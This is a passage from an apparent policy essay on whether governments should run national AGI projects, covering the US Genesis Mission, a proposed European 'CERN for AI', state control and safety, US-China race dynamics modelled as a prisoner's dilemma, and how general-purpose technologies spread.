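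The Commission has since moved on to other subjects. In 2025 it wanted a big national effort on quantum technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). According to a Chinese account, Kuiken, by then vice-chair, said in August 2026 that the Commission's most important recommendation was a national data strategy, including a study of how the government could treat data as an economic asset. China already classes data as a factor of production, like land or labour, and lets companies count it as an asset on their balance sheets.

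USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has chapters on data and on China's attempt to control the whole AI supply chain. A Chinese-language summary published elsewhere lists proposals to require security checks on Chinese open-weight models in sensitive uses, and to make chip exporters prove that sales to China don't reduce American supply. None of the AI proposals in the summary calls for a programme to build AGI. The Commission is now studying something China actually does, whereas two years earlier it was copying what it believed China was doing.

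### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order compares the mission with the Manhattan Project and describes a race for global technology dominance, in which China is plainly a competitor. The Department of Energy runs the mission through its 17 national laboratories and aims to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade.

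In practice, the Genesis Mission is a programme for using AI in science. IFP, an innovation policy think tank, describes it as an effort to build AI into the US Department of Energy's own research and operations through a shared platform. The platform is supposed to connect supercomputers, laboratory instruments, AI systems and scientific data. Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026) reports that the department chose 26 problems for the programme in February 2026.

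FedScoop (2026) reported that month that the mission's director, Darío Gil, expected to show a first working version during the year. He did so on 22 July, after what FedScoop called several delays and false starts. About 278 teams were to get access. The Department of Energy (2026) had selected nearly 300 projects, and it said in another announcement that day that partners had promised more than $800 million in support. Eight months from an order to a demonstration is fairly quick for a government. It's still too early to know whether the platform has made research more productive, and IFP wants Congress to insist on clearer goals before supporting it.

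The mission is much too small to be a project for building AGI. *Genesis Mission* (Myshatyn, 2026) puts the department's supercomputers at more than 4 zettaFLOPs, or 4,000 billion billion calculations a second, in the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses. Together they need about 230 megawatts, less than Huawei's Horinger site. That site has worse chips and only a small fraction of the computing power of the largest American site. The department also uses its machines for other work, such as nuclear weapons simulations.

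The Department of Energy nevertheless now describes the mission as harnessing "Super Intelligence (SI)". Its web page uses the terms SI systems, SI platforms and a global SI race, though "AI" would fit just as well in each case. A Chinese analyst searching American documents for superintelligence programmes would find this one immediately and could badly misread it, much as Americans have misread Chinese uses of *tongyong rengong zhineng*.

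Genesis is closer to China's policies than the Commission's plan was. AI+ also lists science first among the areas where AI should be used, and China also gives researchers public computing power. The resemblance is probably accidental, since both governments have large public laboratories and want more from them.

### A joint project for smaller countries

Few countries could afford even a second-rate frontier laboratory alone, so some researchers have proposed sharing one. *Building CERN for AI* (2025), from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, gives a detailed proposal. CERN is the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments jointly fund. The proposed AI institute would bring together EU members and partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada to develop trustworthy general-purpose AI. It would need about €30–35 billion over its first three years,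 mostly for computing power.

The plan takes its shared membership from CERN and some of its research management from DARPA, the American defence research agency, whose programme managers have a lot of freedom to start and stop projects. It responds mainly to Europe's dependence on foreign AI, most of which is American, and treats China as another competitor rather than an example to follow.

The money would buy a serious laboratory but not a leading one. The total is less than Alibaba planned to invest over three years, and the annual amount is about 2% of what the four biggest American technology companies planned to spend in 2026. Member governments would also want contracts and buildings in their own countries, as Chinese provinces want them in theirs, but no central authority like the Politburo could order them to stop.

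The project could still be useful if the members mostly wanted insurance against losing access to foreign AI models. If a foreign government cut off access, a laboratory a year behind the frontier could supply models to run public services. It could also train people who understand how the best models work. This case for the project is easier to defend than a promise to reach AGI first.

### Would a state project be faster?

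A lack of money isn't holding back the American companies. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, very roughly $30 billion in today's money, and the four biggest technology companies planned to spend more than 20 times that in 2026 alone.

A government could help more by pooling chips. Suppose three laboratories with equal numbers of chips merged, so that one training run could use three times as much computing power. If laboratories normally quadruple the computing power of their largest runs every year, tripling it would provide about nine and a half months of growth at once. That is larger than most estimates of China's current lag. But the country would get this gain only once, and would lose some of it while the three rival companies argued about whose methods to use. The country would also no longer have three teams trying different ideas.

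The Commission's DX rating would work similarly, moving chips from other customers to the project without increasing the supply, at least at first. This could help a lot if AGI needed one enormous training run, but it could hurt if AGI needed a new idea, because a university researcher who lost her place in the queue might have found it.

Faster permits for power stations and factories would increase the total supply of electricity and manufactured goods, and would help private companies as much as a state project. The strongest argument about speed is therefore a reason to build more infrastructure, but it does little to settle whether the state or a private company should run the laboratory.

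### Would it be safer?

The safety case for state control starts with competition between companies. A company that finds something worrying in a new model may release it anyway because its rivals will release theirs. A single national project would have no domestic rival, so it could spend longer on testing. A government could also protect the model from foreign spies better than most companies can, and could keep it from the public altogether.

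Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis took this reasoning further in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). They proposed one secure international institution with the exclusive right to develop the most advanced AI, while its members banned such work everywhere else. This would remove competition between countries as well as between companies, but it would need the agreement of the governments that trust one another least.

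Secrecy is the most serious objection to a national project. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how a researcher publicly resigned from Anthropic that month and warned that AI could threaten human existence. The warning spread widely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on the industry to slow down, and OpenAI promised to do so and paused training of its most capable models. In a classified project, the researcher might have gone to prison for explaining what was wrong, and outside experts couldn't have checked the claim.

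These events also show that companies can slow down without a state takeover. On 29 September, leading AI executives signed a safety accord with President Trump. But the accord was voluntary, and Republican senators had blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. A company that breaks the accord may face only bad publicity, so the episode supports binding rules more than self-regulation.

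Under central control, the level of caution depends on the person in charge. Earlier that month, Trump had dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax". If AGI had been a government project, he would have had the final say over how much testing it needed. In China, the state's power over AI serves primarily to protect the Party. In *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, Puel (2026) also finds this priority in Chen Yixin's essay.

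A successful project would also give a few people an unusual amount of power. If AGI could do the work of soldiers, police and civil servants, a leader would need fewer people's cooperation to stay in office illegally. Private companies could misuse AGI too, but a government already controls the army and the courts. When Axios asked about losing control of AGI, Kuiken replied that he would rather the United States had it than China, which doesn't address whether anyone could control it.

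### The danger of starting a race

A national AGI project could also push a rival into starting one. Thompson describes an argument he often hears, that America must slow down but can't unless China does, and China won't, so America can't. This is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off.

This table gives made-up scores for how well the United States would do, with higher scores better. China's scores would be the mirror image.

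| | China is careful | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States is careful** | 3 | 0 |
| **United States races** | 4 | 1 |

The United States scores one point more by racing, whatever China does. The same is true for China, so both race and score 1 each, although each would score 3 if neither raced.

The result depends heavily on the reward of 4 for racing alone. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that the prisoner's dilemma was real, but he doubted that superintelligence would give China a "decisive strategic advantage". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has suggested that superintelligence could disable America's nuclear forces, but Sheehan said nuclear security experts had trouble believing this. The winner might also lose control of its own system.

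Suppose these doubts lower the score for racing against a careful China from 4 to 2. Being careful is then the better response to a careful China, by 3 to 2, but racing is still the better response to a China that races. If *p* is the probability that China races, being careful scores 3(1 − *p*) on average and racing scores 2(1 − *p*) + *p*, so being careful is better whenever *p* is below one half.

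In this version, much depends on how likely each country thinks it is that the other is racing. An American Manhattan Project would give Beijing good reason to raise its estimate, perhaps past one half, and China might then start the programme that the Americans had feared. In 2025, The Wire China found no sign of a major Chinese investment in such a project, and warned that talk of a race with only one winner was making cooperation harder. But Chinese leaders can see how much American companies spend, so they may already think the United States is racing.

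Soviet spies worked inside the original Manhattan Project, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb only four years after the United States did. AGI might be easier to steal than a bomb, because a thief could copy a finished model's parameters without uranium or a reactor.

### Who gains from a general-purpose technology?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gained most from past industrial revolutions by spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, through their whole economies. He gives less weight to inventing the technology first or dominating one prominent new industry.

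In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany led the world in synthetic dyes and much of advanced chemistry, but the United States became the stronger industrial power. Ding attributes this largely to machine tools, which American companies used to make products from sewing machines to bicycles, and to schools that trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers. A century later, Japan did very well in memory chips and consumer electronics, but the United States had more people who could use computers in other industries.

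This supports China's aim of spreading AI more than it supports China's method. In a 2023 paper, Ding found that China's average global rank was about 14th on measures of innovation but only about 47th on measures of diffusion. He doubts that governments can mandate adoption. Thousands of companies have to discover for themselves where a technology helps, and they need engineers who understand both the technology and the business. AI+ calls for 70% adoption in its target areas by 2027, but a factory that installs a chatbot nobody uses could count as having adopted AI.

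Governments can also help adoption by making a technology easier to afford. Only about one American farm in ten had electricity in the mid-1930s. The federal government then began making low-interest loans to rural cooperatives that built power lines, and by the early 1950s about nine in ten had it. The programme financed something farmers wanted but couldn't afford, and nobody ordered them to connect, so it was closer to a computing voucher than to an adoption target.

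A crash programme for AGI could slow the spread of AI through the economy. If a project with a DX rating, the highest US defence priority, took most of the advanced chips, hospitals and manufacturers would pay more for the AI they already use. Yang and Zhang think the United States may well lead if AGI is the ultimate prize, but that it could build the best models and still lose if most of the value comes from cheap, widespread use.

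People who expect AGI soon reply that Ding's examples won't apply to it. Electricity spread slowly because owners had to rebuild their factories and find people with new skills. They argue that AGI would already have the skills a company needs. The company could use it like a remote worker, and the system could write its own software, train the staff and redesign the business.

The value of a head start in AGI depends on how quickly AGI spreads through an economy. Suppose one country gets AGI a year before another but takes 20 years to spread it through its economy, while the other takes ten. If adoption grows steadily in both, the follower catches up two years after the leader started, when each has reached 10% of full use, and stays ahead for the next 18 years. If AGI instead spreads itself through an economy in one year, the leader finishes just as the follower begins, and by then it may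 have a much better system.

The reply is strongest for work that people do on computers. Even a very capable AI would have to wait for concrete to set, for regulators to approve a drug and for someone to build the robots. It would also need enough chips to run millions of copies. American Affairs says that a superintelligence idle in a data centre would do little for prosperity, and calls the move from software to physical production the hardest step. AGI could shorten some of these delays by designing better factories or robots, but this is untested. A government choosing between a crash programme and wider adoption therefore has to bet partly on how quickly AGI could shorten them.
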